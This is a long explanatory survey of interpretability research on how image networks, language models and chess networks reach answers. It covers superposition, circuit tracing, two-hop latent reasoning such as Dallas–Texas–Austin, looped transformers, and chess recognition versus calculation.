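InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds mainly to cars, but the next layer has no equivalent and spreads information about cars over several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this neuron produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no sign of anything the three have in common.

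Olah and colleagues call neurons that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic. They call it superposition when a network spreads one feature over neurons that also represent other features. Connections between polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

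Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for a different breed of dog, and a car adds 0.6 to all three:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Car readout | Readout for first breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First breed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

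A neuron in the next layer can detect cars by adding the three activations and subtracting 1. Another can detect the first breed by subtracting the activations of neurons 2 and 3 from that of neuron 1. Both neurons set negative results to zero. These readouts work well if dogs and cars appear in separate pictures, but if a picture contains both, the readout for the dog falls from 1 to 0.4. The arrangement uses fewer neurons but causes occasional interference.

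In this example, the information about cars lies along a direction that involves all three neurons. Later neurons can use it, but a researcher who examined one neuron at a time would conclude that the layer had no car detector.

Sparse autoencoders, the method that Stevens and colleagues used to find "blue feathers", look for such directions automatically. They rewrite a layer's activity approximately as

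activity ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is a number that says how strongly the corresponding feature is present. In the example, the ideal result would include a car feature with the direction (0.6, 0.6, 0.6).

The curve neurons in InceptionV1 are a useful test for sparse autoencoders because they don't cover every orientation. Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers found additional curve detectors that can't be seen by examining single neurons, some of which respond to the missing orientations. Some neurons that had seemed meaningless also turned out to contribute to features that people can interpret.

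That alone describes the layer better but does not establish causation. Turning a feature down, as Stevens and colleagues did, could show whether a label depends on one of the newly found curve detectors.

### Which connections a label depends on

Researchers can also start from the label and look for the connections needed to produce it, without first deciding what any neuron means. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) did this for image transformers in *Seeing Through Circuits*. Each module in a transformer receives the sum of earlier modules' outputs, so the researchers treated each earlier module's contribution to a later module's input as a separate connection. They also divided the attention modules into their parallel parts, called heads.

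To find the circuit for a class such as zebras, the researchers took 128 photographs that the network labelled correctly. They paired each with a copy in which software had replaced the zebra with plausible background. They then tested connections one at a time, replacing the activity each connection carried for the original photograph with the activity it carried for the copy. If this hardly affected the score for "zebra", they left the replacement in place. The connections that still carried their original activity at the end formed the circuit.

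In ViT-B, a standard image transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections preserved nearly all the accuracy. The best older method the team tried needed about ten times as many connections for a similar result. Because the researchers changed the activity and measured the resulting label, this is causal evidence that a small share of the connections can carry the information about the object.

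This result doesn't show that a tenth of the network can recognise a zebra on its own, because the other connections still carry activity from a picture of the same grassland without the zebra, which supplies the circuit with the background. Accuracy was also measured only on pictures of the target class, so it doesn't show whether a zebra circuit would misclassify a horse as a zebra. The team did find, however, that the combined circuits for two classes could distinguish between them without further training.

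The circuits also varied when the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different photographs. The number of connections that two circuits shared was 60% to 80% of the number that appeared in at least one of them, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share between 75 and 89. Żukowska and colleagues think the network contains several overlapping routes to the same answer. The search may also be partly responsible, because an early choice between two similar connections affects which ones seem necessary later. Circuits became more consistent when the team used more photographs.

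Circuits for related classes shared more connections. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped more with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which overlapped most with those for rifles. The researchers identified the connections but left the features they carry to future work. The corgi circuits might carry information about ear shape, fur colour or a feature that has no name.

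The most convincing experiment by Żukowska and colleagues concerns a known mistake by CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP often labels a photograph according to words written on it. When words such as "orange" were written in large letters across the pictures, an open version of CLIP gave the written word as its label 39.1% of the time. The researchers located the connections responsible and subtracted the text's typical effect from the activity those connections carried. The network then gave the written word 2.8% of the time, and its accuracy on these pictures rose from 34.7% to 50.0%.

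The researchers chose a strength of intervention that would cut the mistake by about 90%, so a fall of that size was expected. Accuracy on pictures without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, which is more informative. The same intervention on randomly chosen connections did much less to prevent the mistake. In another experiment, on pictures wrongly matched with captions that mention weapons, intervening on random connections reduced the error rate from 11.7% to about 9%, while intervening on the connections the team had identified reduced it to about 5%. The circuit therefore can't be credited with the whole improvement.

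Convolutional networks also contain small circuits for particular categories. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, researchers extracted a circuit for each of the thousand ImageNet categories by removing connections that contributed little. On average, the circuits used 6% of the network and were slightly more accurate than the whole. The abstract suggests that the full network, unlike a single circuit, needs inhibition to manage competition between the pathways for different categories. Pairs of circuits shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections. The circuits kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer, presumably because nearly every category needs edges and colours.

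Finding out what passes between layers requires both a map of connections and a description of the features. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) built a graph in which each point is a concept, meaning a direction in a layer's activity, and each arrow is the estimated influence of an earlier concept on a later one. They applied their methods to two convolutional networks and to image transformers.

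Much of Kim and colleagues' work concerns how to name the concepts. Researchers usually name a feature after whatever appears in the patches where it is most active. In a transformer this can be badly wrong, because attention moves information between patches, and a feature may be active on a patch of sky because of a bird's wing elsewhere in the picture. Kim and colleagues therefore trace the activity back to the pixels that caused it. In convolutional networks, they calculate what share of the activity at each position came from each position in the previous layer. If 70% came from one position and 30% from another, they combine the pixel maps for those two positions in the same proportions. For transformers, they use an existing method that does a similar job.

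To compare ways of estimating the graph's arrows, the researchers then inserted and deleted concepts in one layer and measured the effect on a later one. The best-performing method, integrated gradients, adds up the effects of many small changes along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual activity. This comparison gives the arrows some causal support, but it doesn't establish that the graph could label a picture without the rest of the network. The graph is most useful for suggesting which route led to a wrong label. A researcher can then check the suggestion by changing the activity along that route.

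### Properties first, then the comparison

The clearest evidence of two distinct stages comes from a task that involves comparing objects rather than naming them. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), Michael Lepori and colleagues studied image transformers that had learned to judge whether two simple objects in a picture were the same, meaning that they matched in both shape and colour.

Networks trained on large collections of ordinary pictures before learning to compare two objects often worked in two stages. In the earlier layers, attention mostly moved information within each object, and in later layers it moved information between the objects. A network could in principle compare the objects directly, pixel by pixel, instead. On a harder task, judging whether the objects in one pair were related in the same way as the objects in another, attention first connected the parts of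 each object, then the objects in each pair, and then the two pairs.

Attention patterns alone can't show how a network reaches its answer, since it may move information that it never uses. So Lepori and colleagues looked for separate sets of directions in the network's activity that represented an object's shape and its colour. They then replaced the shape part of one object's activity with that of a different object, and left the colour part alone. If the network compares stored properties, it should now give the answer "different" for two red squares, as if one had changed shape. Such interventions changed the answers as predicted in networks with the two stages.

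This result is more complete than most of the evidence from InceptionV1. It shows that the intermediate results have identifiable content, that changing them changes the answer, and that the comparison uses the earlier stage's output. The researchers also found that a failure at either stage could prevent a network from learning a solution that worked on new objects.

It is less clear how much this reveals about ordinary recognition. Deciding whether two things match naturally ends with a comparison, but naming an osprey doesn't require comparing two objects in the picture. The experiment does show that transformers can learn to extract properties and then operate on them within one forward pass, without anyone building the two stages into the network.

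### Texture, local shape and the names of features

If networks mainly recognise textures, a car circuit could exist but have little effect on most labels. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape about 96% of the time. A standard 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet did so only about 22% of the time. This seemed to support the view that such networks rely mostly on texture.

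Testing a network on images with two conflicting cues shows which cue has more influence, but not how much the network uses the other. Suppose that in images of a cat with an elephant's skin, the skin adds 6 to the score for "elephant" and the outline adds 5 to the score for "cat". The network will classify every such image as an elephant, although it relies on the two cues almost equally.

Tom Burgert and colleagues made a related criticism in their 2025 paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy fell. They found that convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs depend mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of small parts of an object. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence considerably. Networks trained on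 medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

These experiments change the input, so they give causal evidence about which cues affect a label, but they don't identify the neurons involved. The result fits well with the idea that curve and wheel detectors contribute to recognition. It gives less support to the idea that a network must assemble the parts into a whole object, because local shape can be enough for the right label even when the parts are arranged wrongly.

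Texture also makes neurons harder to name accurately. Olah and colleagues point out that a fur detector and a dog-body detector would be active for many of the same photographs, so someone who looked only at those photographs could easily mistake the first for the second. For dog heads in InceptionV1, the weights help to show whether a neuron detects more than fur. Some neurons respond to a head joined to a neck, and the head increases their activation only if it is on the correct side, a condition that detecting fur alone would not require.

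## Language models: recognising a name and answering in two steps

Researchers studying an image network don't know in advance which intermediate results it should contain. If they find no "hooked beak" feature leading to "osprey", the network may have skipped that step or used a different one. Language models allow a cleaner test because some questions have an obvious middle step. Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, unless the answer to the whole question is already stored. If a method can't find Texas in a model that takes these two steps, its failure to find steps in an image network is weak evidence that there are none.

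Single-step questions are a useful comparison. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to recognise a name and retrieve a fact, and a person would mention no intermediate step.

### Joining a first name to a surname

A language model reads "Michael" and "Jordan" as separate tokens, and neither alone is enough to identify the player. The Google DeepMind team simplified the circuit that Pythia 2.8B uses to recall an athlete's sport and found that early attention layers copy the first name to the position of the surname and add the two. Five MLP layers then turn this sum into a state from which a simple probe can read the sport. The simplified circuit picks the right sport out of baseball, basketball and American football for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

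Adding a score for the first name to a score for the surname is not enough to recognise a full name. Suppose a neuron adds these scores and responds to totals above 1. It should respond to the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but not to the invented names "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The totals for the two real names add up to the same number as the totals for the two invented names, because the same four scores go into both. If both real names score above 1, at least one of the invented names must too. The network therefore has to respond to the combination of names and not just to each name.

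A single ReLU neuron can do this:

output = ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

Here "Michael" and "Jordan" are each 1 if the name is present and 0 if it isn't. The output is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith. The simplest hypothesis Google DeepMind's team considered was that many neurons like this work side by side. Each would combine the first and last names of some athletes and directly output everything the model has stored about them. If so, recognising a name would take one step, even though the neurons involved are in five layers.

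The team tested three predictions of this hypothesis. If the five layers work side by side, they shouldn't need one another's results. The team cut the connection between each pair of layers by replacing what the earlier layer passed to the later one with its average. Performance fell significantly, especially when the connections cut were from the first of the five layers. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis. The first layer might change every name in the same fixed way, for example by doubling the surname, and later layers might rely on that change without using any real intermediate result.

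The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, since the model combines the names in the same way for each fact. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, then replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured the effect on each fact. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The only pair of facts with a moderate correlation was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both are years.

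The most informative test measured where the names get combined. For any neuron, the team calculated

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other first name, Jordan) − (Michael, other surname) + (neither name)

where each term is the neuron's average activity for names of that kind. A neuron that responds only to the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. One that adds half a point for each name scores 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0. The team compared the excess in each neuron's output with the part that arose in the neuron itself. At the median, that part was only about 23%. Most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers, so those layers do pass on an intermediate result.

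The researchers were cautious about this experiment because it relies on differences of differences and they made many subjective choices in its setup. But the three tests have different weaknesses, and together they make it quite unlikely that the model answers in a single step.

### Scrambling the name and looking it up

In the team's two-stage alternative, early layers would "hash" the name by turning each full name into a pattern of activity nearly unrelated to the pattern for any other name, even one that shares a first name or surname. Later layers would then look up the pattern. After hashing, a neuron can respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Tim Jordan.

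In its pure form, this is much like the machine that sorts photographs by scrambling their numbers, and the intermediate state would have no describable content.

The pure form is false. It predicts that a probe for an athlete's sport should do no better than chance during hashing, then improve suddenly when lookup begins. Instead, the probe improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for the names of real athletes than for invented combinations of their names, whereas under pure hashing the outputs should be similar in size.

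The idea is partly true, though. If a layer only added a contribution from the first name to one from the last name, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured how far the layers departed from this, on a scale where 100% means the additive pattern has completely disappeared. Most of the MLP layers scored 60% to 70%. The running total, which also keeps the original names, rose from about 30% after the first of the five layers to 50% after the last. The team thinks early layers probably do some hashing while also adding information about the sport, but found this mixed account extremely hard to test.

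They did find one neuron, in layer 5, with a fairly clear role. If one picks a baseball player and another athlete at random, the neuron is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. When the team replaced its activity with its average, the model's prediction error for baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly strengthens a baseball signal that is already present, but it still identified baseball players reasonably well when the team removed that signal from its input. It also responds to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

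"Plays baseball" is readable content that affects the output, but it is also the answer. In the middle layers, the probes found this answer gradually becoming clearer, but no other fact from which the model could work it out, as one would expect from memorisation. So there is good evidence that recognising a name takes several sequential steps, but little evidence that they involve anything resembling premises.

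In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe a way to build MLPs that store chosen facts, but they still consider it an open question how trained language models store facts. An engineer can therefore build a layer that stores facts without knowing whether a trained model stores them in the same way.

### From the name to the answer

Information about the sport has to move from the name to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues described how this works. Early and middle MLP layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. Attention in later layers then extracts the attribute needed to complete the sentence and moves it to the final position. *InversionView* (2024) illustrates their account with the prompt "LGA 775 is created by", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Intel".

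The order matters because a token in these models can't receive information from later tokens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model processes "Jordan" without access to "plays the sport of", so it has to retrieve facts about Jordan before it has information about which ones will be relevant. Ordinary recognition is similar in this respect, since a person recognises a neighbour in the doorway before anyone asks about him.

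In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work on athletes in three newer models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In all three, probes for the sport became much more accurate over a similar range of early layers, from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. Unlike in Pythia, attention modules after layer 2 also affected the information about the sport, so the clear division in Pythia, where attention collects the names and MLPs look them up, may not hold in all models.

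Guo and colleagues also found that these early layers affect the model's answers when the same question is asked in different ways. They retrained selected parts of the models to forget which athletes play basketball, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. The models still gave the old answer 11% of the time when the researchers retrained only the early lookup layers, compared with 77% when they retrained the same amount of the network but chose the parts by their estimated effect on the output. Both methods reduced accuracy on the original kind of sentence to almost zero. Retraining the whole network reduced the old answers to 20% on the multiple-choice questions, so retraining only the lookup layers had a much smaller advantage over that method. The results suggest that later layers use the result of the lookup in several ways, and that many methods for finding important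 components miss the lookup.

This might explain an apparent conflict with *ACE* (2025), which traces "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" through the newer model Qwen3-8B. The most active layers in that trace are deep in the network, though not at the very end. Qwen may store facts in later layers than the other models do. But *ACE* measures how much layers contribute to the answer, and Guo and colleagues found that measures based on the output tend to favour late layers that extract a fact over early ones that look it up.

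The extraction itself is less like a chain. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions the model adds together. The correct answer scores highest because more than one mechanism contributes to it. Suppose one mechanism responds to "Colosseum" and adds 3 to both "Italy" and "Rome", while another responds to "country" and adds 2 to both "Italy" and "France". "Italy" then gets 5, "Rome" 3 and "France" 2. Neither mechanism uses the other's result, and either one alone would leave "Italy" tied with another answer.

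Less therefore happens in sequence than if the model first recognised the Colosseum, then considered the relation "is in the country of", and finally derived "Italy". The model still needs the earlier steps, however. For a name such as Michael Jordan, it has to combine the tokens before it can extract anything about the person.

Some models also represent whether they have recognised a name. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma models and found features that distinguish entities about which a model can recall facts from those about which it can't. When they strengthened a feature for unfamiliar entities, a chat model tended to refuse questions it could otherwise answer. Strengthening a feature for familiar entities tended to make it invent facts about entities it didn't know. The model's representation that a name is familiar is therefore an intermediate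 result that affects the answer, and it is distinct from any particular fact about the entity.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The unstated middle item in a two-step question, such as Texas in "the capital of the state containing Dallas", is called the bridge entity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's long interpretability study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses this question as its introductory example. The study reports that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step towards "Austin", although it writes nothing before the answer.

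They used the transcoder-based version of circuit tracing, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, and drew the result as a graph.

In the graph for this question, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features then activate features that favour the word "Austin". The Dallas features also activate the "Austin" features directly, so the model seems to use a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

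The team checked the graph by changing activity in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the ones for "Austin", but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and for "Austin", but had little effect on the Texas features. This is what we would expect if the model processes the two parts of the question separately and combines them to produce the answer.

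They also swapped the bridge entity by turning off the Texas features and turning on the California features that the model uses for a similar question about a Californian city. The question still mentioned Dallas, but the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had simply looked up a stored answer for "capital of the state containing Dallas", changing Texas to California partway through the computation should not have produced the capital of California.

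This is the clearest evidence in a language model that a single forward pass can go through an identifiable intermediate result. It is weaker evidence about how the model combines that result with "capital". The later layers may look up the capital of whichever state they receive. Alternatively, the California features may raise the probability of everything Californian while the "capital" features raise the probability of every capital, so that Sacramento gets a boost from both. This would be the kind of addition Chughtai and colleagues found, and the swap result fits both explanations equally well.

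Texas still plays a different role from the patterns in a pure hash. The same internal state can connect Dallas, Houston and Lubbock to Austin, and changing it should change the answers to all three questions. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies treat this kind of common cause as a mark of tacit knowledge, as opposed to a list of separate responses. A lookup table for complete questions would need a separate entry for each city.

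The graph leaves out how attention determines where to send information. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that this is because transcoders read and write information only at a single position in the text. The researchers also chose the example because it was simple. It shows that the method can find a real middle step, but not how often models take one.

### Right answers without the middle step

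To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model might go from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. But Yoko Ono appears in many texts about the song, so a model could also associate her name directly with "Imagine" and "spouse". A correct immediate answer therefore wouldn't show whether the model had used Lennon. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses this question as an example of one that models can answer by writing out the steps but often get wrong when they have to answer immediately.

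In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Sohee Yang and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by excluding questions whose starting point and answer were likely to have appeared together in the training text. They then measured how often models could answer the full question when they could answer both of its parts. The best models did so 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. The models also represented the bridge entity more often for the kinds of question they were better at.

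A general inability to take two steps can't explain such a large difference between countries and years, because both kinds of question have the same structure and the same models do well on one and badly on the other. Whether a model can reach an answer through an intermediate result seems to depend heavily on what that result is.

In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that models sometimes take a shortcut instead of retrieving the facts a question depends on. When the researchers artificially strengthened the retrieval, the models reasoned better, so the facts were in the weights and at least some of the errors came from not using them.

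The evidence becomes harder to interpret for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two, three and four steps, or hops, in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. To find out when each entity became available, they copied the activity at one token and layer into a different prompt, which contained short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. The model then continued the text as though the copied activity were the next item to describe. If it described Texas, the researchers counted Texas as readable at that token and layer.

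If a model works through the hops in order, the first bridge entity should become readable before the answer. These are the average earliest layers for questions that Llama 3 answered correctly:

| Hops | First bridge entity, read at the end of the subject's name | Answer, read at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

For two hops, the bridge entity appears before the answer, as expected. For four, the answer tends to appear before the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. They conclude that the model doesn't resolve the hops one after another. They think early layers retrieve many loosely related facts, possibly including the answer, and later attention layers select from them.

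GPT-J fits the orderly account better. On the same measure, its answer appeared later than the first bridge entity for three- and four-hop questions too (layer 5.1 against 3.6 for three hops, and 9.5 against 5.4 for four). The method shows only when an entity becomes readable, so an answer readable in layer 4 could be a tentative result that later computation confirms by another route.

Liu and colleagues tested this by corrupting activity at different tokens and measuring how much less likely the correct answer became. Early activity at the end of the question had a larger effect than activity at the subject in GPT-J, but a much smaller one in Llama 3. So the early appearance of the answer seems to matter relatively little in Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion. The researchers compare this early answer to an intuition that can influence the final judgement, more strongly in the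 weaker model and on longer questions.

I suspect that the questions are partly responsible. One can calculate from their results how often each model answered the full question when it could answer every part separately. For Llama 3, this was 59% for two hops and 41% for both three and four. If each join between two facts independently succeeded 59% of the time, the rates would be about 35% for three hops and 21% for four. This comparison is rough because questions of different lengths may differ in other ways, but the higher observed rates are what one would expect if the model could often guess the end of a long chain without following it. Yunzhi Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that models could still answer some multi-hop questions after losing the knowledge needed for the first hop, which is also consistent with guessing.

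### How many hops models manage

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tested more capable models around the end of 2025 with questions designed to make guessing harder. For example, one question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts connect the two in this way. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning.

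Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of the two-hop questions and about a third of the three-hop ones. Every model was at or close to chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered about a tenth of the two-hop questions. So models became much better at this in under three years, but the longest chain they could complete reliably was very short compared with the number of layers they have.

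Llama 3 8B is far smaller and older than Gemini 3 Pro, so its 41% on four-hop questions is unlikely to mean that it can follow four steps when Gemini can't. More likely, many of Liu and colleagues' questions have answers that a model can reach without following the chain. That would also make it less surprising that the answer becomes readable before the bridge entity.

The Gemini figures may be too high. Greenblatt mentions a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text that Google's service didn't return. To make this happen less often, he put 20 example questions with immediate answers before each question.

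He also found that models did better when the prompt repeated the question several times or was followed by filler, such as a row of numbers. Redwood Research had used the same technique on mathematics problems, with instructions to answer with only the number. On two-hop questions, accuracy rose smoothly as he added repetitions or filler.

The additional text goes through the same layers as the rest, in the same forward pass, so it adds room for parallel work but barely raises the limit on serial depth. Repetition may also help because, when the model processes "Tesla" for the second time, it has access to the whole question and can retrieve his age at death instead of facts about electricity. The improvement is therefore evidence that the models were limited by something other than the number of layers, at least on the questions that repetition helped them answer.

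### Facts that arrive too late

A model can fail on a two-hop question even if it has enough layers for two lookups. In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues proposed that the bridge entity often becomes available too late. Suppose a 32-layer model identifies Texas in layer 20, but the weights that can retrieve its capital are in layers 8 to 15. A forward pass never returns to those layers, so the model can't use the second fact even though its weights store it.

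To test this, they took activity from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. In the example, layers 8 to 15 would run again with Texas already identified. In some models, this corrected more than half of the wrong answers. A question counted as corrected if any of the many possible choices of layers worked, so some corrections may be luck. Still, the result shows that a trained model can contain the facts needed for an answer and fail only because it could not use them in the right order.

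The problem is more severe for facts a model has learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented facts about invented people, so the original training text could not contain a shortcut. A model might learn from one document that a person is married to Russ, and from another that Russ was born in a certain city. It could then name the spouse's city of birth if allowed to write out the steps, but did no better than chance if it had to answer immediately. Models could answer immediately when the two facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt.

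Models could also combine an invented fact with one they already had, so the failure doesn't mean that they can't take two steps. A likely reason is that a fact from ordinary text has appeared in many contexts, so a model may store it in several layers or in a form that other lookups can use. Training on a few documents about Russ probably doesn't make his birthplace available to later layers, after the model has identified him as the subject of the question.

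Looped transformers can avoid this by applying the same block of layers repeatedly, so a fact in the block's weights is available on every loop. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined models with a four-layer block that other researchers had trained to follow chains of invented facts. Each question gave a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model had to find every intermediate entity from its weights. It had been trained to output only the last entity.

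The bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain. To test whether the model used them, Massoli and colleagues took two ten-hop questions with different starting points but the same remaining relations. Partway through the first, they replaced the part of the activity that identified the current entity with the corresponding part from the second. The model then gave the answer to the second question in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the loop at which they made the change. From the second loop on, random changes of the same size produced that answer at least 67 percentage points less often.

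As a further control, the researchers copied in activity from questions on which the model had reached the same entity by a different route and still had the same relations to follow. The original answer survived in more than 99% of cases, so copying activity from another question does not in itself disrupt the chain. The answer depended on which entity the model had reached and hardly at all on how it had got there. This is stronger evidence for a chain of intermediate results than anyone has produced for an ordinary language model.

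The hops don't correspond neatly to layers or loops. After a change to one entity, one more loop through the block, which has only four layers, usually changed the next two entities in the chain and sometimes the third. One of the models could answer 80% of six-hop questions after two loops, or eight layers. This is longer than the logarithmic shortcuts that are possible in theory when the chain is in the text, but it means that a four-hop question can take far fewer layers than a modern language model has.

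The same researchers found that a looped model may use many loops to recall a single fact even when it doesn't need them. They trained looped models on invented biographies of up to 100,000 people, choosing employers, universities and other details at random so that the models could only memorise them. With an 11-layer block and eight loops, the details of 20,000 people became almost fully readable after about four loops, and those of 100,000 people after nearly seven. These results alone do not show that a larger memory requires a longer search.

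But these models had been trained only to give the correct answer after the last loop. When Massoli and colleagues trained models to give it after every loop, and gave each loop its own way of reading out the answer, nearly all the information was available after the first loop. These models recalled the facts about as well as the earlier ones. The earlier models had taken seven loops to look up a memorised fact because nothing in their training favoured doing it sooner.

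## Chess networks: recognising a move or calculating ahead

A chess master who glances at a position and plays a good move is the standard example of recognition without calculation. Chess is also a good place to look for hidden calculation, because we know that calculating would involve considering moves nobody has made yet. For example, a player might see that giving up a knight forces a pawn to take it, which then lets the rook give checkmate. If a network does something similar in one forward pass, some of its internal states should represent those later moves, and changing those states should change the move it plays. The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" also has a known middle step, but its wording specifies that step, whereas a chess position doesn't indicate whether the player needs to look ahead.

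### Patterns that suggest moves

The theory that masters recognise good moves grew out of an experiment on memory. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each one from memory. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner did with real positions.

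The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon thought he saw familiar groups of four or five pieces, which they called chunks, and had to remember only about five chunks. Recognising the whole position made little difference. In a later test, the master recognised four of nine positions within a second, but he recalled them only slightly better than the others (83% against 79%).

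Chase and Simon also used chunks to explain how masters choose moves. Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or even fewer, but better ones. Chase and Simon proposed that practice replaces slow, conscious reasoning with fast, unconscious perception, so a master can literally see the right move. *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) gives an example of the advice a chunk might bring to mind: if a column has no pawns, consider moving a rook there. Simon later wrote that intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition.

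On this theory, a player makes a fast move in at least two steps, first recognising a pattern and then retrieving the move that goes with it. Neither step involves calculating a later position. The process is much like a language model recalling an athlete's sport from the athlete's name.

Stuart Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, objects that rebuilding a position is a different skill from playing chess. He accepts that chunks probably explain the memory results, but points out that Chase and Simon only speculated that chunks also explain play. He keeps the view he and his brother held earlier, that experts don't retrieve stored cases when they play. He cites a brain-imaging study of people learning a simplified form of Japanese chess over 15 weeks. When they had to choose moves quickly, activity in areas associated with learned skills increased over the training. This is some evidence about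 where the brain stores the skill, but not about how many steps the brain takes to use it. Simon and Dreyfus disagree about how experience is stored, but neither thinks that a fast move has to involve calculation.

### Grandmasters in a hurry

If chess skill depends mostly on recognition, masters should play almost as well when they have less time to think. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Fernand Gobet and Simon found support for this in the results of a top grandmaster who played about half a dozen other grandmasters at once. They reported that he played only slightly below his tournament strength, although he had much less time for each move.

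In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst challenged this conclusion. They checked grandmasters' games with a chess program and found more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in games at normal speed. They argued that looking ahead matters more than Gobet and Simon had claimed. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003), Gobet replied that the data support the recognition theory. The theory had always allowed for some search, with chunks helping the player choose which moves to examine and judge the positions at the end of each line. It therefore also implies that extra time should reduce mistakes.

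The two findings are compatible, since a grandmaster can make more mistakes in fast games and still play very well. But even a rapid game leaves time for some calculation, which researchers can't prevent in a human player, whereas they can turn off the search in a chess program.

### Strong play without a search program

A chess engine normally tries out moves, replies and further replies, and evaluates the resulting positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, investigated how well a network could play without such a search. They took positions from ten million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates. The researchers then trained transformers to predict the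 estimate from the position and the move alone. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass, and the program plays the one with the highest score.

The largest network has 16 layers. In blitz games, which last only a few minutes, it reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more fully, and that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the network sometimes switched back and forth between ways to win, so when its five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

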